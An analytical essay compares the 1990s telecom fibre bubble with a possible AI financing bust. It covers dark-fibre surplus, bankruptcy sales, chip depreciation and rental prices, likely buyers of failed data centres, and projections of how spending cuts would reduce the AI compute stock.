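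The surplus also doesn't depend much on exactly how fast the internet grew. Most internet companies kept their traffic figures secret, and Odlyzko concedes that his evidence was often circumstantial. The consulting firm RHK estimated that internet traffic was tripling each year rather than doubling. At that rate, total demand would have grown about tenfold by the end of 2001, but capacity would still have grown almost 50 times as much.

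A correct demand forecast didn't necessarily save a company. Global Crossing built the first transatlantic cable that didn't belong to a group of established phone companies, and planned to sell capacity to newcomers. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023), a discussion among network engineers, Odlyzko writes that its business plan correctly assumed demand would double each year. But it also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. They didn't, and many were building for growth of 1,000% a year. Global Crossing's expansion into networks on land added to its troubles, and accounting scandals followed.

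### How much of the fibre did anyone use?

Engineers call a strand of fibre "lit" if equipment is sending light through it and "dark" if not. Goswami says US carriers laid about 80 million miles of fibre and that 85–95% of it was dark at the peak of the boom. Only 2.7% was in use by 2002, according to an article that an engineer cites in the 2023 discussion.

The figure of 80 million miles almost certainly counts strands rather than cables, because that much cable would go around the Earth more than 3,000 times. A mile of cable with 100 strands would count as 100 miles of fibre, so the total is a poor measure of how much digging the carriers did.

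The two estimates of idle fibre may also measure different things. Fibre mileage grew fivefold in four years, so if carriers had lit every strand from 1997 and none of the new ones, 80% of strands would have been dark in 2001. Carriers could have left even more dark by sending extra wavelengths down the strands already in use, so 85–95% is plausible as the share of strands that were dark. The share of potential capacity in use would have been much smaller than the share of strands lit. Even if the 1997 network had been full, four times the demand on 500 times the capacity would have used only 0.8% of it. The 2.7% figure therefore makes more sense as a share of capacity than of strands.

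Odlyzko's growth figures are more reliable than either estimate of the dark-fibre share, because he checked them against traffic data from many networks. The dark-fibre estimates rest on much less evidence, and more than 20 years after the crash he was still asking engineers for solid data from even one large carrier.

Another common claim is that the surplus took about a decade to absorb. If demand had kept doubling each year after 2001, it would have grown 125-fold in seven years and restored the 1997 balance between capacity and demand by the end of 2008. At 60% growth a year, this would have taken about ten years. A decade is therefore a reasonable estimate if carriers eventually used the fibre they had laid. Odlyzko's impression is that they never lit much of it, because better fibre came on the market first.

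Some of the unused capacity was useful, because companies wanted fast responses and a mostly empty link responds faster than a full one. Odlyzko's best example is the link between the Swiss academic network, SWITCH, and the United States. From May 1996 to February 2001, its traffic grew by 88% a year while its capacity grew by 165% a year, so the share of capacity in use fell by about four-fifths and users got better service.

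### New owners

Once a network is built, its owner will keep it running as long as customers pay more than the cost of power, repairs and staff, however much it cost to build. The same thing happened after Britain's railway mania of the 1840s. Odlyzko says in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that hardly any of the finished lines went unused, because they earned enough to cover their running costs even though investors had lost their money.

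Other companies also bought three fibre networks whose owners had gone through bankruptcy in 2001 or 2002. Level 3, whose chief executive had repeated the myth about traffic, survived the crash and bought the networks of two former rivals, Williams Communications in 2005 and Global Crossing in 2011. Another network company, Zayo, bought 360networks in 2011. The cable companies that avoided bankruptcy still lost 90% or more of their peak value, according to Transformer.

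Buyers could get a failed network for a tiny fraction of its cost. Iridium, a satellite phone company rather than a fibre carrier, was the most extreme example. The Australian website Caslon reports that Iridium invested around $6 billion, launched its service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy the following August. Private investors then bought it for $25 million, less than half a cent for each dollar invested, and kept the satellites in service.

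A sale like this can hold back new construction for years. Suppose a carrier borrows $1 billion at 8% to build a network that costs $40 million a year to run. It needs $120 million a year to cover interest and running costs. After the carrier fails, a buyer borrows $50 million at the same rate to take over the network. The buyer needs only $44 million a year, so it can cut prices by more than 60% and still cover its costs. A third company that wants to build a new network has to borrow the full $1 billion, and can't match those prices. Customers benefit from the low prices, but no one has a reason to build until the surplus capacity is gone.

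Bandwidth became much cheaper. By early 2001, Odlyzko had noted that prices on transatlantic links were falling rapidly, and Goswami says that by 2003 companies could build data-heavy businesses that would have cost too much before the boom.

The ducts were often the most durable part of the investment. They last for decades, and much of the cost of a cable comes from digging the trench and installing the duct. Carriers commonly laid four ducts at once, pulled fibre through one and kept the other three for later. Odlyzko believes that in at least some cases carriers later used the empty ducts for newer and better fibre. Engineers in the same discussion disagree about the old fibre. One argues that most of it was of a standard type that should still work with modern equipment. Another knows of a large city that is abandoning its old fibre to install better cable, and expects construction work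 to cut the old strands eventually.

Even in the 1990s, some of what investors paid for lost its value quickly. Carriers sold capacity on undersea cables through 25-year contracts. Odlyzko calculated that a customer whose traffic doubled each year would need almost ten times as much capacity after three years, and might then find the original link not worth the trouble. He thought the customer should have spread the cost of the contract over about three years instead of 25.

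### What the crash delayed

The crash hit the companies that built networks much harder than those that sold services over them. Carriers' total revenue was still rising after the crash, according to Odlyzko. Mobile services were booming and local phone companies were stable. Long-distance carriers were losing revenue, mainly from phone calls, but their data business was growing. Even Global Crossing's legitimate revenue from data was increasing.

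Noam reports that network companies cut their capital investment by half after the crash. Equipment makers suffered most because they earn money only from what carriers add to their networks, while carriers earn money from the whole network in use. Shipments of telecoms equipment began to fall sharply in 2000, according to Gasman (2005), and Noam says that the equipment makers collapsed and telecoms research withered. The industry stabilised in 2004, but spending didn't return to its boom level.

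Construction can fall without delaying what users can do. Some of the cancelled cables would have run beside others that were already empty, so users lost nothing when they were cancelled. A lack of capacity also doesn't seem to have been holding demand back. US internet traffic doubled again in 2001, a year into the bust, and *Internet Traffic Growth*, a paper Odlyzko wrote after the crash, found it still growing at close to that rate.

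The Swiss link provides a more direct test, because its capacity rose in sudden jumps. In December 1998 SWITCH tripled the capacity of a badly congested link, and traffic growth sped up only briefly. In 2000 it raised capacity from 64 to 310 megabits per second in two steps, and traffic kept doubling each year. Since a fivefold increase in capacity barely changed traffic growth, a carrier that cancelled a similar increase probably didn't slow growth much. SWITCH was only one network, but Odlyzko saw the same steady growth at many other institutions.

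It is harder to tell whether the crash delayed home broadband. Odlyzko's *The many paradoxes of broadband* found that households were taking it up very fast by most standards, although many people at the time blamed its slow spread for delaying the technology industry's recovery. The surplus fibre ran mainly between cities, so it did nothing to replace the slow connection between a house and the local exchange. Carriers with large debts may have upgraded those connections more slowly. But Odlyzko found that most new products took about a decade to spread widely, even on the internet, so much of the wait would probably have happened without a crash.

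### Research that depended on new shares

The crash probably did more lasting harm to research at young companies than to the fibre networks. Research is hard to finance with loans, because a lender can't seize and sell an unfinished idea. Young technology companies therefore relied on selling shares to fund it, and the crash made that much harder.

In *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), Brown, Fazzari and Petersen studied how much this mattered, using data on listed US companies from 1990 to 2004 in seven high-tech industries, including drugs, communications equipment and software. They called a company young for the first 15 years after its shares appeared in a standard database, and mature after that.

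Martinsson (2009), in *Equity Financing and Innovation*, applied a very similar method to Europe and sets out the model. In simplified form, it is:

research this year = effect of last year's research and its square + effect of sales + effect of cash flow + effect of new shares + firm effect + year effect

Research, sales, cash flow and new shares are measured relative to the company's assets. Last year's research and the sales figures help account for what managers expect from future research. The firm effect captures lasting differences between companies, and the year effect captures changes that affect all of them. If a company can always raise the money it needs, cash flow and new shares should not increase its research after accounting for the other factors in the model. If they do, a shortage of money was probably limiting its research.

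Brown and colleagues found that both sources of money had significant effects on young companies and none on mature ones. The effects were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the research boom of the 1990s. Young companies spent an average of 19.4% of their assets on research each year, compared with 9.8% for mature companies. They raised an average of 26.8% of their assets each year by selling new shares, while mature companies raised very little that way.

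Research spending during the bust fits this explanation. *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector* (Brown and Petersen, 2007) compared companies that had gone public since 1970 with older ones in the same six industries. The newer companies' research spending rose and fell with their share sales in the late 1990s and early 2000s, while the older companies' spending changed little, although they faced the same crash.

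The comparison is imperfect because the crash may also have damaged young companies' prospects more than their older rivals'. If so, the young companies would have cut research even if investors had still been willing to buy their shares. The models account for expectations only indirectly, through past research and sales, which would not immediately reflect a sudden loss of confidence.

Martinsson's results for Europe give partial support. He studied about 700 listed high-tech companies in ten countries from 1995 to 2004. In Britain, research at newly listed companies depended on share sales, much as it did in the United States. In the other nine countries it didn't, even though new share sales there fell by a larger proportion, from a peak of 70% of assets to 9% in 2001, compared with 103% to 41% in Britain. A collapse in share sales therefore reduces research only where companies were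 using the money for research.

The newer companies did enough research for their cuts to matter nationally, but they didn't dominate it. In 2000, those in Brown and Petersen's six industries did about 24% of all research by listed US companies. If they had cut their research by 30% and other companies hadn't changed theirs, that total would have fallen by about 7%.

The leading newcomers in Brown and Petersen's study raised an average of about $20 million from venture funds and more than $1 billion by selling shares to the public. Venture funding also depended on the stock market, because funds typically expect a company to go public, find a buyer or close within three or four years. When new companies could no longer easily go public, the funds lost one of their main ways of getting their money back, so they had less reason to support the next group of start-ups.

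The research that companies cancelled is easy to overlook because it left no idle cables behind. Some of it would have failed or duplicated other work. Other cancellations may have delayed products by years, but no one can say which products or by how long.

### Why traffic could keep growing

Carriers could handle internet traffic through the bust because they had already built enough fibre for years of growth. By the end of 2001, the ratio of potential capacity to demand was 125 times its 1997 level. If demand then doubled every year, it would have risen eightfold by the end of 2004, when the industry had stabilised. Even if carriers had laid no new fibre in those three years, the ratio would still have been about 16 times its 1997 level. Carriers did have to buy equipment to light more strands, but this cost much less than digging new trenches, and they were still investing at about half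 the earlier rate.

If carriers had owned only twice the capacity they needed, one year of doubling traffic would have used up the surplus. With no surplus at all, traffic could have grown only as fast as carriers added capacity, and halving investment would have slowed that growth almost at once.

AI companies have much less spare capacity. In Northern Virginia, the largest US data centre market, less than 1% of rentable space was empty in 2024, according to Goswami, and the newest AI chips were also scarce. If AI companies are still using nearly all their capacity when a bust begins, a cut in new construction will affect them much sooner than it affected internet users.

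## Would data centres and chips keep running under new owners?

A failed company's data centres would probably keep running, because they cost little to run compared with what they cost to build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, or about 2.4% of the building cost. The fibre networks that outlived their owners also cost little to run compared with what they cost to build. But fibre ducts last for decades, while more than half the money in an AI data centre goes into computing equipment that companies expect to use for five or six years.

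### What a buyer would get

The broker Bernstein estimated a slightly lower building cost of $35 billion and broke it down by component, according to the news report *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The table combines Bernstein's cost breakdown with lifetimes and electricity costs calculated from Epoch AI's model.

| Part | Nearest counterpart in a fibre network | Share of building cost | Working life | Electricity per year, 1 GW site |
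|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Trench and ducts | 5–9% | Land has no limit; building roughly 11–20 years | Very little |
| Grid connection and power equipment | None of similar size | 29–33% | Roughly 11–20 years | Counted under cooling |
| Cooling | None of similar size | 4% | Roughly 11–20 years | $70 million, with power losses |
| Chips, servers and their network | Lasers and other equipment at the cable's ends | 58% | 5–6 years in company accounts | $520 million |

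Epoch AI assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of its rated power on average, that the site draws 14% more electricity than the equipment uses, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. The yearly electricity bill is then about $590 million. The other $310 million or so of running costs pays for maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water. To cover the investment and a return on it, Epoch AI adds a yearly charge of 24% of the servers' cost and 13% of the facility's. If servers last five to six years, those percentages imply a life of roughly 11–20 years for the facility.

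A carrier could multiply the capacity of an old cable by changing the equipment at its ends. The owner of an old data centre can install new chips, but that may cost more than half as much as building the data centre did. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) notes that new chips may also need different buildings, power and cooling.

Idle chips also lose value faster than dark fibre, which could sit unused for years until traffic arrived, because each new generation of chips leaves them further behind.

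### How long do AI chips stay useful?

Companies record the cost of a chip as depreciation, spread over the years they expect to use it. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies used to allow three or four years for servers and now allow five or six. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast, and took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it retired early. But at about the same time Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion, according to the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Meta also allows seven years for some non-AI servers, according to the news site CTech.

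The investor Michael Burry thinks these useful lives are too long, and estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2026) describes a similar argument by Brightman, who contrasts AI hardware with steel mills and railway tracks, which owners wrote off over 40 to 45 years. Cooper doesn't think the long lives show manipulation. Two companies can plan to replace the same chip at different times, and one that overstates its chips' lives will have to report the loss later.

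This dispute is mostly about profits. If Burry is right, technology companies have been earning less than they report, which could help start a financing bust. But a chip doesn't stop working when its owner writes it off. Rajgopal points out that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove the accounting right or the investment worthwhile. The compute stock depends mainly on whether anyone would still pay to use the chips.

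Rental prices are better evidence of that, and at first they fell steeply. An hour on Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, cost $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and $2.84 in October 2025, a drop of 57%, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Supply then ran short, and one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when chips without a long contract had sold out, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In September the H100 reached $3.28, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). In mid-October customers were paying $2.74 while providers advertised $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These measures differ too much to make one price series, but the H100 was not close to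 worthless after four years on any of them.

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, was also in demand. Ornn, a company that sells data on chip prices, reports in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September 2026, up from 74% in March, even though the number on offer had grown by 13%. This may be partly because the A100 is cheap enough to compete on some work. Ornn calculated that running one openly available model cost $0.12 per million tokens (the pieces of words that a model writes) on an A100 and $0.27 on an H100. On another model the two cost almost the same, and the much newer B200 was cheaper than both. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has a customer for A100s until 2029, and that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, it rented them out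 again at 95% of the original price. The article also cites an unnamed Google chip architect who in 2024 put the life of such chips at one to three years, which now looks too short as a general rule.

All this evidence that chips have long lives comes from a shortage, when customers who can't get new chips take old ones. Even so, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the typical advertised price of the oldest chips, those from before 2020, fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while that of chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The fall in H100 prices up to October 2025 is probably a better guide to a bust than their rise since then.

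Chips also break. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, gives a failure rate of about 9% a year. This figure is based on a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,384 H100s, which was interrupted 220 times by faults in chips or their memory. At that rate, if every fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced any, 75% of the chips would still work after three years and 62% after five. The real losses should be smaller, since engineers can repair some faults. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large research computer with A100s and H100s, and projects that bigger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover failures. An owner short of cash could provide that spare capacity by taking parts from some servers to repair the rest.

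### The price at which an owner switches a chip off

Owners keep chips running, as they do fibre networks, for as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power, staff and repairs.

Bernstein's figures can be used for a rough calculation for Nvidia's GB200 systems, which hold 72 chips in each rack. A rack costs $5.9 million including its share of the site, so $35 billion buys about 430,000 chips. Each chip accounts for about $47,000 of computing equipment and $35,000 of building, power and cooling. If customers rent each chip for 7,000 hours a year, or 80% of the time, Epoch AI's $0.9 billion of yearly running costs comes to about $0.30 per rented hour. Epoch AI's yearly capital charges add $1.61 per rented hour for the computing equipment, at 24% of its cost, and $0.65 for the building, power and cooling, at 13%. Now suppose the owner goes bankrupt soon after opening the site, and a buyer pays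 20% of what the site cost.

| Per rented chip-hour | Original owner | Buyer at 80% off |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $1.61 | $0.32 |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $0.65 | $0.13 |
| Running cost | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Rent needed to recover the investment | $2.56 | $0.75 |
| Switch-off price | $0.30 | $0.30 |

If the rent falls to $1.50, the original owner can't repay its investors but loses less by running the chip than by stopping. The buyer makes a good profit at the same price. At $0.50, even the buyer regrets the purchase but still keeps the chip running. Either owner would switch it off only if the rent fell below $0.30. The same chips therefore run with or without a bankruptcy sale, but the sale determines who earns the money and, as with fibre, lets the new owner undercut anyone who has to buy new equipment.

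The $0.30 figure is approximate, partly because Bernstein and Epoch AI may not mean quite the same thing by a gigawatt. It would be about $0.46 with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Bernstein uses. A neocloud that leases its building has a higher switch-off price because it must also pay the landlord. If the building rent matched the $0.65 in the table, the neocloud would leave when chip rents fell below about $0.95. But a landlord with no other tenant would do better to accept a lower rent than to have an empty building.

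Market rents are far above these levels. On November 28 the B200, a close relative of the chips in the example, rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That price would have to drop by 97% to reach $0.30. Two more falls as large as the one between 2023 and 2025 would take the H100's rent from $2.74 in October to about $0.51, which is still above the estimate for the GB200, even though the H100 uses less power.

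In normal times, owners often retire chips that still earn more than they cost to run, because newer chips would make better use of the same power. In a bust, owners that couldn't afford new chips would have less reason to retire their old ones, and would probably keep running them longer than today's replacement plans suggest.

### Who could buy

The hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) are the most likely buyers. Their combined capital spending was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At an 80% discount, everything that xAI and four leading neoclouds bought for $38 billion in 2025 would cost $7.6 billion, less than 4% of the hyperscalers' capital spending in that quarter. They also want the capacity, as Microsoft had to cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers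 delivered capacity late. Their own finances could stop them, however. In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending at five large technology companies to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

Some AI developers could also buy a failing supplier's data centres and chips, or take over its contracts. Anthropic has the most obvious reason to do so, because it committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports those sums and finds that neoclouds are spending far more cash than they bring in. Elon Musk is another possible buyer and has predicted such a sale. In October he warned that lenders were turning away from the more than 200 neoclouds, according to *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Musk's SpaceX had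 just borrowed $40 billion for chips.

Lenders might end up running some sites themselves. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to xAI that gives the lenders the right to take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis, and rent it out until they have their money back. They would need people who can run it, because a faulty chip can corrupt a training run without any visible error, and the team on site may be the only people who know which racks overheat. If that team left, the new owner could probably still rent out servers one by one, because a fault in one server would affect only one customer, but training a single model across the whole cluster would be much harder.

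The remaining possible buyers are foreign investors and governments. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects state-backed funds to be among the buyers, just as a Singaporean state-linked company bought most of Global Crossing in 2003. Feeley also thinks some government may decide that a site with power is too important to close. A foreign owner of an American data centre could leave the chips where they are. Chips are easy to ship, but moving them abroad would be subject to export rules.

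Feeley argues that buyers will want the grid connection more than the chips, since Nvidia makes more chips every quarter while power takes years to arrange. The supporting evidence is that US power projects completed in 2025 took a median of 61 months to go from connection request to operation. This is only indirect evidence of how long a new data centre must wait, because the figure doesn't cover data centres. Still, a company with money but no power would have good reason to pay well for a finished site.

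Existing contracts can lower a data centre's price or prevent its sale, because a buyer may inherit a customer who pays an old, low rent or a lease that ends soon. The rating agency Moody's reports in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that US data centre leases once ran for 10–15 years, and that AI companies now want shorter ones to match the life of their chips, with options to renew. A site built around one company's chip design may also have few other potential users. Rajgopal notes that specialised equipment can be worth much more to its present owner than to anyone else.

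Unfinished sites are the hardest to save. If a developer runs out of money when the building is up but has no chips inside, the buyer must still raise about 58% of the original budget during a bust. If the site also has no grid connection, the buyer gets little more than land and a building. Much of what neoclouds such as Nscale have announced is still at these early stages.

### Cheap compute, but for whom?

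A surplus of chips would hurt the companies that own them and help those that rent them. A cloud company can't undo a data centre it has built, but an AI developer can quickly cut its compute budget and look for lower rents. If it halves its budget while rents fall by 60%, it can rent 25% more chips than before. A bust would then be a disaster for cloud companies but might not set the developer back at all.

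Lower rents wouldn't be enough for a developer that had lost most of its own funding. If its budget fell by 80% and rents fell by 60%, it could rent only half as many chips as before. The two falls would probably happen together, because AI developers are the clouds' main AI customers and rents would collapse only if many of them stopped paying. The discounted chips would then go to companies that still had money, such as a hyperscaler with its own AI lab, and some might go to users who don't do frontier research.

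Even a rich developer may not benefit from lower rents right away. If Anthropic's contracts with Nscale and Lambda fix the price, a fall in market rents won't reduce what it owes them. Anthropic's $81 billion share offering would pay for about two years of compute at its third-quarter rate, which Epoch AI puts at close to $40 billion a year. But Epoch AI also finds that this spending has quadrupled each year. If that continued, compute would use up the $81 billion in less than a year, not counting Anthropic's revenue.

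### Was there any surplus in late 2026?

There was no sign of a glut of chips. According to Ornn, the B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in early September. The November price was about 40% higher, although the two prices may have been measured differently. New chips were hard to make as well as to rent. SemiAnalysis found that the surge in demand in early 2026 had already raised the price of memory, gas turbines and data-centre space. Epoch AI estimated in May that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips.

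Chip rents rose between June and September while AI debt issuance fell 80% from its June high, as Parekh reported. So idle chips weren't the reason lenders pulled back. Tighter credit may have pushed rents up a little, since neoclouds that can't borrow don't add new chips. If a neocloud failed in these conditions, other companies would compete to buy its data centres. The data centres would hardly stop running, and the buyer would be unlikely to get an 80% discount.

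A bust could end the shortage quickly, though. SemiAnalysis says new funding rounds at Anthropic, OpenAI and smaller labs helped drive demand for chips, so investors' money pays part of today's rent. Feeley expects a surplus of chips in 2027, with power still scarce, and says a lasting recovery in H100 rents would change his view. He saw no such recovery on October 25. But his figure for the decline in rents stops in October 2025, and rents on one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40% in the next five months.

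### Would China gain?

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a bust could help China in the long run. American AI companies would lose funding, raise their prices and turn towards rich customers and defence contracts. Chinese companies, which draw on state money as well as private capital and favour smaller open models, would then sell cheap AI to the rest of the world. Customers who had built Chinese systems into their infrastructure would find it expensive to switch back.

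Part of Chatham House's reasoning is out of date. It wrote in December 2025 that language models were reaching a plateau, but METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. The prediction of higher American prices also depends on chip rents. Developers that had been selling below cost would have to charge more, but a surplus of chips would lower their costs. Chinese developers also have little revenue to fall back on if their own investors become nervous. Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI firms together had about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

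The argument is mainly about who sells AI, which doesn't necessarily depend on who owns the chips. If Microsoft buys the chips in an American bankruptcy sale, no computing power moves to China. China's share of the world's compute would grow only if American companies cut their building by more than Chinese companies did. Suppose American companies own 100 units of compute, Chinese companies own 20, and both plan to double. If a bust halves the American additions but doesn't affect the Chinese ones, American companies end up with 150 units instead of 200, while Chinese companies still reach 40. China's share of the two countries' compute is then 21% instead of 17%.

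Export rules could change this somewhat. In December 2025 the US government said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. With that permission in force, second-hand H200s from failed American companies might go there too. Chatham House thinks a bust would more likely lead the US to tighten the rules, and points out that smuggling makes them hard to enforce.

### How long the transferred capacity would last

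Data centres that are already running, with power, customers and their own engineers, would pass to new owners most easily. Chips installed in 2026 would probably be worth running until at least 2031, though more of them would fail over time and they would fall further behind newer designs. The AI Futures Project's August medians for the Automated Coder milestone range from November 2027 to January 2030, within that period, so a bust would be unlikely to delay the milestone by taking existing chips out of use.

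A data centre's building and power supply could stay in use into the late 2030s or beyond, but only if someone pays for new chips. Fibre carriers had enough spare capacity to go years without spending heavily again. The buyer of an AI data centre gets one that is already running at full capacity, and has perhaps five years before most of the equipment needs replacing.

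## How soon, and by how much, would a spending cut reduce available compute?

If installed chips keep running under new owners, a financing bust reduces compute mainly by stopping new chips from arriving. How quickly it does so depends on how long new capacity takes to build and how much of it companies have already ordered.

### Lead times

A developer that needs a few hundred more chips can usually rent them within days, but one that needs a million has to wait for somebody to build a data centre. Epoch AI estimated how the lead time between deciding to build capacity and first using it grows with the size of one developer's investment in compute.

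| What the developer has to wait for | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

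Build times vary a lot between projects. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion will probably take four or five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, though it says the figure could be as low as four months.

Long lead times delay both the damage from a bust and the recovery. If lenders stopped funding very large data centres in 2027 and resumed in 2029, the first newly funded ones would open in 2031 or 2032.

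Benjamin Todd has written about what a crash in AI shares would mean. A reader argued to him that a bust would slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI progress depends on exponentially growing investment. Todd replied that past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have any effect, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. The reader came to think it less likely that falling investment and disappointing AI would reinforce each other. Todd conceded that a stock market crash had become more likely to reduce investment than when he first wrote about it, because debt now paid for more of the build-out.

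"A couple of years" is about right for buildings but probably too long for chips, which are installed last. Suppose every company stopped ordering chips on January 1, 2027, but finished the buildings it had started. Chips take about half a year to arrive, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows another one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its first use. The last new chips would therefore start running between October and December 2027. After that, finished buildings would stand empty and the compute stock would shrink as old chips wore out. Growth would last longer only if companies had ordered chips further ahead and couldn't cancel the orders.

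### Which orders could companies cancel?

By November 2026, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is more than three and a half times the $107.6 billion of data centre revenue Nvidia reported for its latest quarter. Since Nvidia sells chips for more than it pays for the parts, the $390 billion probably covers well over a year of output at the current rate.

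These promises bind Nvidia rather than the companies that buy its chips. If customers cancelled, Nvidia would have to find other buyers for chips it had largely paid for. It could cut prices or finance more of its customers itself. Either step would put chips into data centres that lenders no longer wanted to fund.

The best evidence about developers comes from Anthropic's filings for its share offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic was spending about $39 billion a year on compute in the third quarter, so its bill would rise by roughly 80% within a year even if it signed no more contracts, although the obligations include some items other than compute.

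Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). But it pays only as the clouds deliver, and it gets no compute from a contract if the supplier can't finish the data centre. That risk is greatest for the capacity due furthest in the future. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 at $125–150 billion.

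Other contracts are much easier to leave. According to inter.capital, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for the use of its Colossus data centres, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since signed further deals with SpaceX, and their terms may differ. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion of its $9.9 billion third-quarter compute bill on expensive short-term capacity. Even a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments may therefore be able to drop a large part of its current compute within months.

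When a developer cancels a rental contract, someone else can rent the chips. The world's compute stock falls short of what was planned only when a company cancels a data center or a chip order. If Anthropic left Colossus, it would lose research compute, but a rival might gain the same amount.

Anthropic would probably not need to cancel much compute in the first year of a bust, even though its customers can leave far more easily than it can get out of its own commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many customers can cut their use with little or no notice, and that those with firm contracts owed it only about $10.8 billion of future business in June. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash at $131 billion in October, before the share offering, and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If revenue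 fell by half, to about $34 billion a year, Anthropic would need another $37 billion to cover the $70.7 billion, plus whatever it spends on staff, and it could pay this from its cash. Chief executive Dario Amodei has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its expectations so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weaker than expected.

Projects that already have their loans, like Hyperion, are also fairly safe. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors financed data centres and Google-designed chips for Anthropic. They lent about $15.2 billion for the buildings before construction began and committed $34.5 billion for the chips, to be paid in about 16 stages over a little more than a year as the racks arrive. The chip supplier, Broadcom, guarantees most of the chip debt. The later stages would be in doubt mainly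 if Anthropic stopped paying.

One commenter on an online forum guessed that a developer needs about two years' notice to cancel an expansion cheaply and one year to postpone it at a manageable cost. Companies would have less notice in a bust, so they would probably complete much of what was due within a year and drop projects planned for 2029 or later, which would cost them least to cancel.

### How much smaller would the stock be?

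A simple equation gives the size of the shortfall:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start − retirements + spending × compute per dollar

Let one unit be the compute that $1 billion of capital spending buys in 2026. Suppose the world starts 2026 with 600 units, owners retire 15% of their stock each year, and a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, Epoch AI's historical estimate for AI chips. Baseline spending follows Wachter and Wachter's totals for the five big companies, $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027, then grows 30% to $1,417 billion in 2028. In the bust, spending in 2027 and 2028 is half its 2026 level, or $377.5 billion a year.

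At the end of 2026, the compute stock is 600 × 0.85 + 755 = 1,265 units. A year later, the baseline stock is 1,265 × 0.85 + 1,090 × 1.3, or about 2,490 units. In the bust, it is 1,265 × 0.85 + 377.5 × 1.3, or about 1,570 units.

| End of year | Baseline | Bust | Shortfall | Baseline, one-year lag | Bust, one-year lag | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,265 | 1,265 | none | 800 | 800 | none |
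| 2027 | 2,490 | 1,570 | 37% | 1,440 | 1,440 | none |
| 2028 | 4,510 | 1,970 | 56% | 2,640 | 1,710 | 35% |

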